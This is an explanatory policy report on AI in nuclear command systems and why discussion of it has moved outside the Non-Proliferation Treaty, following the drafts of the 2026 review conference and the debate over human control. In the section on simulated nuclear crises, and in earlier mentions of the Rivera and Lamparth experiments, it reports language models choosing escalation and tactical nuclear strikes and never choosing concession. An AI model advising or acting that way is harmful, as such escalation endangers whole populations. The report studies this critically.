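# Discussing AI and nuclear risk outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

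## The treaty, nuclear command systems and where AI enters them

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the principal international agreement on who may possess nuclear weapons. States adopted it in 1968, it took effect in 1970, and its members normally meet every five years to review how well they are complying. Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI) to help detect attacks, advise commanders and guide weapons. Some of these uses affect nuclear forces directly, and many more affect them indirectly. The NPT's meetings have no working group on emerging technologies, and the United Nations reported that the 2026 conference closed without consensus on a text. Governments that want to discuss AI and nuclear risk therefore have to do much of it elsewhere, whether among allies, in groups that cut across alliances, at summits on military AI, or directly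 with their rivals.

### The treaty and its review cycle

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In return, they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the states that already have nuclear weapons commit to pursue disarmament. Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), also prohibits the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons or control over them to anyone, or helping non-nuclear-weapon states build them.

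Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argue that non-proliferation obligations limit how far states can cooperate on the safety of AI in nuclear weapons. They expect any auditing of the data behind such systems to stay within each government, or at most to be shared between close partners such as the United States and Britain. The same limit applies in any other forum governments might choose.

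Five countries count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty because they had built and tested a device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Four other countries have nuclear weapons but are outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined (Israel neither confirms nor denies its arsenal), and North Korea joined and later withdrew. Reaching Critical Will's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a disarmament group's guide, puts the membership at 189 after that withdrawal. If an NPT conference agreed on language about AI in nuclear command, four of the nine nuclear-armed states would have had no part in it.

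Article VIII provides for a review conference every five years. VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, explains that a preparatory committee meets in each of the three years before the conference, and again in the conference year if members need a fourth session. Each session lasts ten days, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear threats. The pandemic delayed the 2020 conference until 2022. The United Nations records that members then shortened the next cycle to meet again in New York in 2026.

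The conference divides its work among three main committees, which the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists as disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear technology. According to the briefing book from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the preparatory committee fixed the division of agenda items for 2026 in May 2025, a year before delegates arrived. AI was discussed on the margins. *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026), an online briefing in February by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, covered what AI could mean for each of the three subjects.

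Towards the end of the conference, its president consults delegations about disputed wording and puts a final draft to the full meeting on the last day. The draft passes by consensus, meaning that no member formally objects, so any one member can block it. Since the draft is normally adopted or rejected as a whole, a dispute over one paragraph can prevent the adoption of agreed language on a different subject. It is still up to governments to carry out a text that passes, and NTI points out that the treaty has no provisions for verifying disarmament commitments.

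### Nuclear command as a chain

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars track the object in flight. Staff at a warning centre assess whether the signal comes from a missile, whose missile it is and where it is heading. If they believe the warning is real, senior officers brief the national leader and set out options. The leader decides whether to give an order, and communications networks carry any order to the crews of submarines, missile silos and bombers.

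Nuclear command systems differ between countries. In France, Russia and the United States, the leader alone can decide to use nuclear weapons, while China may require a collective body's approval, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). Russia and the United States also keep forces ready to launch within minutes on warning of an attack, before any warhead has landed. China and India typically store their warheads apart from the launchers in peacetime.

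Most of the concrete AI work is in sensing and assessment, the first stages of the chain. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early-warning systems as already semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

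Further along comes the advice. SIPRI distinguishes software that organises data, software that predicts what will happen next and software that recommends a course of action. The recommending kind comes closest to the leader's own job. At the order itself most officials want AI kept out, but they draw the boundary tightly. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, rejects "no AI in NC3" as a garbled version of what he and his colleagues wanted. He expects AI throughout warning and detection, with only the decision to use the weapons reserved for the president. (How far back human control should reach is something states still dispute.)

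The last link, transmission, has the longest history of automation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, so that a launch order could still go out if an attack killed the leadership. Modern work on networks is more modest, and Scharre and Depp (2026) identify NC3 cybersecurity as an area of continuing American work.

AI also affects nuclear forces through systems outside the command chain. SIPRI (2024) considers delivery systems and conventional forces alongside NC3. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly steer itself once deployed. Conventional forces matter because they often share equipment with nuclear forces, which specialists call entanglement. For example, the same American satellites are used to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads.

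### How AI could raise or lower the risk

Nuclear risk is usually assessed in terms of strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. Nuclear weapons can also be used without anyone wanting it. SIPRI distinguishes deliberate escalation from inadvertent escalation, in which a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental escalation, which is caused by a mistake or an unauthorised act.

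AI can shorten the time leaders have for a decision even if nobody installs it in a nuclear system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, describes how AI-enabled systems can speed up military operations. Faster conventional fighting leaves leaders less time to notice an error. How much this matters depends on nuclear posture. A government that plans to launch on warning already has only minutes, and neighbours such as India and Pakistan face short missile flight times. Where warheads are stored separately from their delivery systems, the launch procedure is slower regardless of the software.

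The warning itself may be wrong. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and developers have to rely on missile tests and simulations because nobody has data from a real large-scale nuclear attack. An adversary can also tamper with the training data or the live feed. SIPRI cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who chose not to report an apparent missile attack that turned out to be a false alarm, as evidence for the value of human judgement. The case can also be read as an argument for better machines, which might not have raised the false alarm.

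A less sceptical officer might have passed the alarm on. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output without scrutiny, is an old problem in air defence, and opaque models make it worse because users cannot see how the system reached its answer. Under time pressure, users may be unable to check even a system they understand. Software is also much better at computing where a missile will land than at inferring what a rival government intends, and in a nuclear crisis the rival's intentions may matter more. Su and colleagues add that operators can also mistrust a sound system. SIPRI also cites a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues put large language models into fictional crises and found that they often picked escalatory options. This is weak evidence about real command systems, because the models are now several generations old and we can learn little from a role-play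 about software that a military has built and tested for the job.

Better tracking also threatens stability. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could retaliate. States protect these weapons by moving launchers around on land and hiding submarines at sea, but AI that sifts surveillance data faster could help an enemy find them. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* quotes John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calling continuous AI monitoring of other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing".

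SIPRI is less alarmed. It thinks large and varied arsenals will probably remain able to survive an attack in the near term, while smaller ones such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. But even if its arsenal could survive, a government that doubts its deterrent may build more weapons or feel pressure to fire early in a crisis. SIPRI thinks such doubts are probably behind part of China's build-up. Conventional weapons already endanger nuclear forces, as Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar.

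Entanglement also makes cyber operations risky. A state might use AI to mount a sophisticated attack on a satellite system, hoping to blind an adversary's conventional forces. If the same system serves nuclear forces, the adversary may conclude that its nuclear deterrent is under attack and respond accordingly. Even espionage carries some of this risk, because an intruder who is only reading data looks much like one who is preparing sabotage.

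AI also offers some real benefits. Agahi notes that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, and AI could spot unusual sensor readings that indicate a faulty instrument. It could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, giving operators a second reason to believe or dismiss an alarm. AI that helps defend command networks would make them harder to break into or tamper with.

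Whether the gains outweigh the dangers depends largely on how governments use the gains. If software settles in one minute a question that used to take five, a leader could have four more minutes to think, or the military could shorten its planning timetable and use up the time saved. Surveillance poses a harder problem, because a tool that reassures a country about what a rival's launchers are doing also shows where they are. To the rival, this improvement in warning can look like preparation for a first strike.

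### What outsiders know about current use

Very little is publicly known about AI in nuclear command systems, and most of it concerns the United States. Scharre and Depp say that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which has concentrated on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. By contrast, Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* says that machine learning and AI are increasingly integrated into nuclear command systems. Both accounts may be right, since a very large military can still produce a small but steady number of projects in a low-priority area.

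Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) reports that in October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said AI would give "decision advantage" and stressed the need for a human decision in the loop. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems, according to Salem's *STRATCOM*. In these remarks, neither commander identified a specific system or the link in the chain where it works.

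Contracts offer more detail, but they are evidence only that an armed service bought a product, not that the product feeds a nuclear warning centre. The New Republic, in an openly critical article of June 2026, describes a $200 million US Air Force contract with Rhombus Power, whose software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 proved accurate. That 78 percent accuracy rate means little for nuclear warning without knowing what the predictions were about and how many of the misses were false alarms. The company also takes credit for easing a flare-up between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use.

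There is even less public evidence about the other eight states. SIPRI reported in 2020 that every nuclear-armed state had made military AI a priority, but this is not evidence about nuclear command. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that how AI is entering each country's military is "obviously a well-kept secret". This makes talks on the subject awkward from the start, because the participants with the most to explain have the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

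### Risk reduction, tracks and like-minded states

Most of what governments could agree on about AI falls under risk reduction, which means making nuclear use less likely, above all by accident or misreading, without limiting the number of weapons. Arms control limits weapons, and disarmament eliminates them. A rule that two independent sensors must confirm an attack before anyone alerts the president would be risk reduction, because it wouldn't change the number of warheads. Arms control over AI would be much harder to police. Inspectors have traditionally relied on physical activity and tangible evidence, and Su and colleagues observe that those methods are poorly suited to AI.

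Many risk-reduction steps are confidence-building measures. These are usually voluntary, such as a notification or a shared definition, and make a state's conduct easier for other states to understand. SIPRI suggests that military hotlines and notification regimes could be adapted to the risks of military AI.

Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 is for officials only, Track 2 is for outside experts only, and Track 1.5 includes both. A workshop SIPRI held in Stockholm on 22–23 September fits Track 1.5. Diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, worked through three scenarios of AI and nuclear escalation. The workshop included people from more nuclear-armed states than the NPT, which has only five of the nine as members, but no participant could commit a government to anything.

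The looser term "like-minded" describes states that choose to work together because they already share a position on an issue, whether or not they are allies. France, Britain and the United States are a clear example. In 2022 they submitted a joint paper to the NPT conference that committed all three to human control over every action critical to a decision on nuclear use. The 2024 Blueprint for Action from the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) repeats that commitment almost word for word and has more than 60 endorsers, but it is unclear whether they are like-minded. The Blueprint leaves open what human control entails, and nuclear-armed states differ in how they authorise nuclear use and how much they disclose about it. Pakistan and the United States both endorsed the Blueprint, but they may mean different things by human control.

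## Why the treaty has no working group on emerging technologies

In *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* (2024), Heather Williams proposed a Science and Technology Working Group to make AI part of the NPT's regular business. Williams directs the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She thought the treaty risked becoming irrelevant because its politics had stalled while technology moved on. Her list of emerging technologies also included 3D printing, space systems and hypersonic weapons.

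The group would study the risks of new technologies, work out ways to reduce those that bear on nuclear use, and look for technologies that could help. A nuclear-weapon state and a state without nuclear weapons would co-chair it. Williams suggested Britain and Mexico, or the United States and South Africa, citing Britain and Norway's joint work on verifying disarmament as a precedent. She also wanted to involve people who may never have dealt with the NPT, such as engineers, companies and younger specialists, and to give governments from the Global South a larger role. She writes of "a group" of states forming the new body, which suggests that willing states could start it without waiting for a conference to approve it.

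Williams had little existing text to build on. The draft final document of the 2022 review conference, which Russia blocked, contained the word "technology" 27 times, but she found only one sentence about what emerging technologies could do to nuclear risk or disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states would have tried to learn more about and reduce the weaknesses that "potentially disruptive new technologies" and cyber tools create around nuclear weapons. They would also have refrained from any actions involving those technologies that could increase nuclear risks. The sentence does not mention AI, and Williams points out that the draft did not explain what the steps would be. She says her group's whole agenda comes from the draft, although the sentence she quotes does not mention beneficial uses.

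Most of the obstacles she names are long-standing. The agenda is already full, and discussing AI would take time from disarmament and non-proliferation. Working by consensus keeps all states involved but slows progress. Most of the work also happens between the formal meetings, often in regional groupings or among like-minded states, so a new subject would further strain delegations that are already stretched.

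The split between states with and without nuclear weapons is harder to manage. Many of the states without them are disappointed with the nuclear powers' record on disarmament, and so support the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a separate agreement that bans the weapons. To them, a new body on technology could look like a way of avoiding disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states are also divided among themselves, and Russia's war in Ukraine has made their talks more difficult. Williams hoped that joint work on technology would ease the split between states with and without nuclear weapons, but she also expected that split to hinder the work.

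The same obstacles would slow down any new body, not just one on AI, and the treaty's procedures rarely change. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided over the 2026 conference, said at its close that the NPT's mechanics had not been updated in about 26 years, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

### The AI wording, draft by draft

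AI got further in the 2026 negotiations than in those of 2022, at least at first. Viet circulated a "zero draft" on 6 May, which left more than two weeks for bargaining, and he kept it to 13 pages. The 2022 draft was much longer, with 187 paragraphs reviewing the past and 102 looking ahead, by Elbahtimy's count in *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026).

The zero draft already called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). It also had a passage on reducing the risks from emerging technologies, which covered the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces and interference with communications and command systems, according to the United Nations summary.

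Many states supported the human-control wording, but several wanted it to cover decisions on nuclear use explicitly. A military could keep its weapons under human control by having people guard every launcher, while the president relied on software to decide which ones to fire. Several delegations also complained that the draft did not adequately address AI in nuclear command. Viet responded to them in Rev.1, which he circulated on the evening of 13 May. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* quotes Rev.1's new language in paragraph 60 on the risks from emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence".

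Viet's team prepared the next draft, Rev.2, over the following weekend. It called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and asked for the risks from AI to be reduced (Elbahtimy, 2026, *One Day To Go*). It also urged the nuclear-weapon states to keep their forces at the lowest feasible levels of alert and to set up notification and data-exchange agreements. Switzerland and other middle powers had pushed for this kind of risk reduction throughout the conference.

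By Thursday 21 May nearly all of it had gone. For Rev.3, Viet cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45 and replaced the human-control clause with a reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" in a list of risk-reduction topics. He also weakened the wider request to the nuclear-weapon states, asking them only to "explore voluntary measures". The old wording on technology would have given other members a standard to hold a government to, even without any means of inspection, whereas a government could satisfy the new wording just by taking part in a discussion.

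The last text came out around midnight at the start of Friday 22 May. It had been cut to eight pages and kept the general phrase about technology. InDepthNews (2026) reports that the language on AI in nuclear command had disappeared, which is fair with respect to explicit mentions of AI. The UN comparison of the first and last texts confirms that the passages on human control, entanglement and interference with command systems were gone. It also shows that the language on crisis communications and contacts between militaries was more developed, which could be useful after an incident involving AI.

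### Who objected

Sethi and Samudra (2026) report in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that Russia called the reference to human control of nuclear weapons unnecessary. Support for the language had been unusually broad. They list the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those who endorsed some version of it. Cambodia stressed that no government can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

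InDepthNews goes further and says Russia alone had opposed the AI language in the earlier drafts. This is plausible, since Williams had already counted four of the five nuclear-weapon states as committed to keeping a human in the loop by early 2024, including the three behind the joint paper of 2022. But public evidence from the last week is thin. Delegates began commenting on Rev.2 on Monday 18 May, starting with the preamble, and after two full sessions they still hadn't finished it. The United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), a transcript of Monday afternoon's session, shows them arguing over which articles of the treaty to cite in a clause on peaceful nuclear energy. In Rev.1 the AI wording had been much later in the text, in operative paragraph 60. By Tuesday some governments had asked to continue the meeting behind closed doors, according to Reaching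 Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026).

Viet therefore dropped the human-control clause when outsiders could no longer follow the debate. Russia may have been the only state to speak against the clause in the earlier open sessions, but other governments could have privately asked Viet to remove it, or kept quiet because Russia's objection was enough.

Sethi and Samudra blame the nuclear-armed states as a group, saying these states want to leave human responsibility for nuclear use unsettled so they can bargain over it in future negotiations. The only objection they describe is Russia's, so this is more a suspicion than a finding. It does fit a wider pattern reported by Flatoff and Kimball (2026) in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, in which the treaty's five nuclear-armed members worked together to remove commitments to specific steps on reducing the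 number and importance of their nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball don't say whether the five also targeted human control.

### Failure over Iran, and the wait until 2028

The conference broke down mainly over Iran. One paragraph of the last text said Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected the reference and objected that Viet had removed earlier wording about the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet decided not to put the text to the conference, so neither side had to block it in public. He said there were difficulties with more than one section, but called the Iran paragraph "a very important reason" for the impasse.

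The disputes that Flatoff and Kimball describe do not include AI. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the last text, which included the phrase about technology. A dispute about uranium enrichment and air strikes therefore prevented the adoption of a mild line about AI-type risks. The practical loss was small, because adoption would have given members only an agreed reference to "discussions", far short of Williams's working group.

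The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed text. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thinks these failures point to deepening divisions over what the treaty is for. He also noticed little regret over the loss of the draft. By the last day, Viet had cut so much from it that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared whether it passed.

Members did agree that the preparatory committee will meet in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, and that the next review conference will take place in New York in 2031. The Netherlands and other states had proposed holding the conference in 2030 but found too little support. A working group on technology would have to wait five years if it needed a decision by a review conference, and even an informal discussion at a preparatory meeting is two years away. Volunteers of the kind Williams had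 in mind could start sooner.

### Rand's case for a separate forum

Some specialists had doubted from the start that the NPT was the right place to discuss AI. *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* (Rand, 2024) responded to the July 2024 preparatory meeting in Geneva, where calls for more discussion of AI seemed almost unanimous. Supporters hoped that a shared interest in avoiding AI accidents would get rivals talking again. Lindsay Rand, a researcher at Stanford, thought that bringing AI into the talks could just as easily make things worse.

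Her first premise is about issue linkage, which means making progress on one subject depend on concessions in another. Russia had repeatedly refused arms control talks with the United States, arguing that it could not separate them from the war in Ukraine. Rand expects the same to happen with AI. A government worried that its missiles might not survive a first strike could refuse to discuss AI in its command system until its rival agreed to cut the weapons that threaten those missiles. The rival would probably say no, and both problems would become harder to solve.

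The 2026 conference partly supports this premise, since the last reference to emerging technologies was lost with the rest of the package. But Rand's greater fear is that AI would deepen other disputes, and there is no sign that the human-control clause made Iran or the United States less willing to compromise. Viet seems to have treated the clause like other contested passages and removed it. If Sethi and Samudra are right about the bargaining chip, AI may still become linked to other disputes in the way Rand describes.

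Rand also worries that vague talk about AI transforming nuclear war encourages hype, and a government that believes its rivals are about to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to race. Governments that want to lead the world in AI may also suspect that a broad discussion is meant to hold them back. She wants talks to start with something narrow and technical, such as using AI to analyse satellite images for verification, or settling the disputes that such analysis might cause. She would leave AI in nuclear command for later because it is contentious and hard to define.

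The 2026 drafts support her on this point. The early versions named specific subjects, including interference with command networks. As Viet searched for wording that nobody would oppose, these gave way to "risks and benefits", a phrase that could cover almost anything. Consensus tends to make a text vague, and nobody can run a technical discussion on a vague text. A working group might do better, since its members could begin studying a problem without first agreeing on every sentence.

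Her remaining premise is that diplomats at nuclear meetings aren't required to know about AI, though they may know a good deal, and that formal sessions often exclude outside specialists who could help. She wants governments to brief their officials beforehand and include technical experts in the talks. This is an argument against the NPT as it operates now, and Williams had designed her working group partly to correct the same weakness.

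Rand wants governments to discuss AI in a new forum devoted to it, whose findings could later feed into the NPT and the meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states. Her model is the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which grew out of a review conference of another treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This example supports Williams's case almost as well as Rand's, because it shows that a treaty's own members can create a specialised group. It is also a warning to both, because the group, as Rand concedes, had still not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon.

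### The case for keeping AI in the treaty

The NPT's main advantage is its membership, which the United Nations puts at 191 parties. (Counts differ, partly because other members do not accept North Korea's withdrawal as legally valid.) A new forum would have to recruit its members one at a time, and the governments most reluctant to discuss AI could stay away. They can also stay away from the NPT's discussions, and diplomats from only 130 states took part in 2026, but the treaty still binds absent members. The treaty cannot help with the nuclear-armed states outside it.

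States without nuclear weapons have more to lose if the discussion moves outside the NPT. They would suffer from a nuclear war started by a faulty warning, yet they are excluded when the nuclear powers talk among themselves. Williams saw a technology agenda as a chance to give them, and the Global South in particular, more influence. Much of the support for human control in 2026 came from such states. Inside the NPT, they also have a legal basis for questioning what the nuclear powers do, because Article VI commits members to pursue disarmament.

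In Rev.3 of his draft, Viet proposed that each review conference hold a session for each of the five nuclear-weapon states, at which other members could examine its national report. UNODA would have collected questions in advance. A government could have asked, for instance, whether software ranks the options that a president sees after a missile warning. Viet weakened the proposal in the last text, limiting the exercise to the next review cycle and moving it into a "private plenary", a term he left vague. The original version still shows how the NPT could deal with AI without a new body, provided that the five states were willing to answer.

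Any discussion of AI under the treaty would also raise the dispute over disarmament. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states including Ireland, Mexico and South Africa, objected to the last text's emphasis on "strategic risk reduction". It feared that the nuclear powers would delay disarmament until they judged the world stable enough. Its members could raise the same complaint about AI, since the nuclear powers might cite safer command systems as another reason to keep their weapons. A separate forum would avoid some of this friction, but only by leaving out disarmament, which many of the treaty's members consider the most important question.

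The case for discussing emerging technologies within the NPT is strongest for civilian uses, because the treaty also covers nuclear energy and safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states are not diverting civilian material to weapons. AI that interprets satellite images could help with this work, and members would need to decide how far to trust its findings. Technology may also make cheating easier. Williams cites the concern that 3D printing could make nuclear weapons simpler to develop, although this has not happened yet.

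AI in verification, which Rand suggests as a first topic, therefore fits within the treaty, even though she would rather not burden it. The topic also matches the part of Williams's agenda about beneficial uses. Members could discuss it in Vienna in 2028 without asking any nuclear-weapon state to describe its command system, the kind of disclosure these governments are least likely to make in front of 190 others.

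## What states would discuss: human control, command networks, incidents and testing

Talks on AI and nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty would mostly cover how far human control should extend, attacks on command networks, incidents involving AI, and how states test their systems. On each subject, governments would have to work out how much to disclose and whether anyone could verify the others' compliance.

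### Two readings of human control

In the narrow sense, human control means that a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping used wording of this kind in 2024. The 2022 joint paper by France, Britain and the United States uses a broader definition, covering "all actions critical to informing and executing" such a decision. This includes the warning and advice a leader receives and the actions of the crews who carry out the order.

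Other formulas fall in between. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch. In 2024 the US Congress endorsed the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", as quoted in the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*. Both formulas add execution but leave out the information behind the decision.

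The broad reading is harder to apply because, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), neither the nuclear-armed states nor the others have fully worked out which critical actions must stay in human hands. Some governments have published enough to start a list. In the United States, the defence secretary approves nuclear plans, while Strategic Command and the regional commands nominate and vet targets. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council advises it. Russia's 2024 doctrine mentions receiving data on missile launches and judging how serious a conventional threat is. Negotiators could go through these steps and ask what a person has to do at each one.

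Long-running talks on autonomous conventional weapons suggest some of what states would discuss about human control. A 2024 UN report, summarised by SIPRI, says operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and must be able to use their own judgement, limit the weapon's tasks, change its mission and switch it off. But the nuclear powers disagree about human control even for conventional weapons. Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss forms and degrees of human involvement, and the United States prefers the term "human judgement" to "human control".

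### Three test cases

A warning system that ranks incoming objects by how likely they are to be nuclear missiles is the closest of the three cases to current practice. The narrow reading allows the ranking because the leader still decides. Under the broad reading, people must control the ranking because it informs the decision. A duty officer has that control if they can examine the radar and infrared data and overrule the software, but not if they see only a score and have two minutes to act on it. The United States relies on several independent sensors to confirm an attack, and software that merged their data into one score could hide a disagreement between them.

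Sometimes there is too little time for real human control. SIPRI cites an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said that in May 2025 the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, worries that an AI system could report an attack that isn't happening. It describes the pledges by the United States, France, Britain and China as covering the final decision to launch. That description fits China's pledge, but the 2022 paper would also cover a false report if its signatories took the word "informing" seriously.

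A planning tool might give a leader a short menu of options. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by its director, Daryl Kimball, warns that menus written by algorithms may leave out creative solutions. Such a menu would also satisfy the narrow reading, because the leader still chooses. But if every option on it is a strike, the tool has already ruled out waiting. Human planners can also leave out options, and staff prepared nuclear options in advance long before AI. But a leader can ask an officer why something is missing and hold the officer responsible for the answer. The broad reading would require people to set the criteria for discarding options and the leader to be able to see what the tool had discarded.

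The last case is a pre-delegated retaliation system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which leaders switch on in advance. If it passes authority to a surviving crew after an attack, a person still takes the final step. If it sends the launch order itself, its defenders would have only a weak argument that it meets even the narrow standard. A person chose to activate it, but did so before knowing whether there would be an attack, or what kind. The broad reading clearly excludes the fully automatic version, in which a machine determines that an attack has happened and carries out the response.

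Letting a computer launch nuclear weapons has some strategic appeal. According to War on the Rocks, it makes leaders' threat to retaliate more believable because they can no longer choose to hold back, but computers can fail. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to delegate a launch to machines, and that AI instead raises the risk of nuclear war through arms racing and miscalculation. If so, the narrow pledge mostly forbids something no government plans to do, which would help explain why so many are willing to make it.

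### Why "human in the loop" is not enough

Diplomats often shorten the narrow pledge to "human in the loop". Kimball and the European Leadership Network both call this principle necessary but insufficient. Their views are not independent, since Kimball's association is a partner in the network's project, but NTI (2025) raised the same concern in a study that drew on interviews with 32 experts. NTI worries that AI and other new technologies can make the information people rely on less reliable. Requiring a president to approve every launch offers little protection if the president's information is false.

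Speed is another problem because faster operations may weaken oversight of both the plans and the decisions that follow from them (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). A crisis can also begin well before a leader considers launching anything. The New Republic gives the example of "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. Keeping a human in the loop on one side does not reassure a rival that believes its missiles are being disabled. Still, on any sensible interpretation, the pledge rules out the fully automatic form of Perimeter, so critics want to add to it rather than drop it.

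### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and fear of a first strike. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

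On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, and the two did not have to match. The models chose their actions at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident, which moved the action one to three steps up the scale. Only the side that had the accident was told that the escalation was accidental.

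In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The only exception was GPT-5.2 playing itself. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately in one game, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that an accident escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 changed most under time pressure. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent.

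The rules account for some of this. The side that escalates further gains territory, and a big enough gain wins the game, so a model playing to win has good reason to escalate. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings firmly, and that he could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from the scenario it came with. He had no human players for comparison, but he cites an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

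The study shows very little about real command systems, for largely the same reasons as the 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues. Payne himself says that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His models had no advisers to object and no officers who might refuse an order, and software that classifies radar tracks is a different kind of program. His results are more relevant to the planning tool in the second test case. If a model's advice shifts from restraint to nuclear strikes because someone mentions a deadline, a person choosing among the options it offers needs to know that. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario.

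### The problem of checking software

Governments could make the narrow pledge without revealing anything. The broad pledge would mean little to a rival unless governments also said which steps in the command chain use AI, what it does there and who can overrule it. The rival still could not verify what they said.

Inspectors can count missiles, but Su and colleagues point out that AI does not necessarily change a weapon's physical signature. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a military had used AI, and would find it even harder to measure how much AI had influenced a decision. Su and colleagues consider the access needed for verification "practically impossible" with nuclear systems, even between cooperating states. Even if a government let inspectors in, it could change the software after they left.

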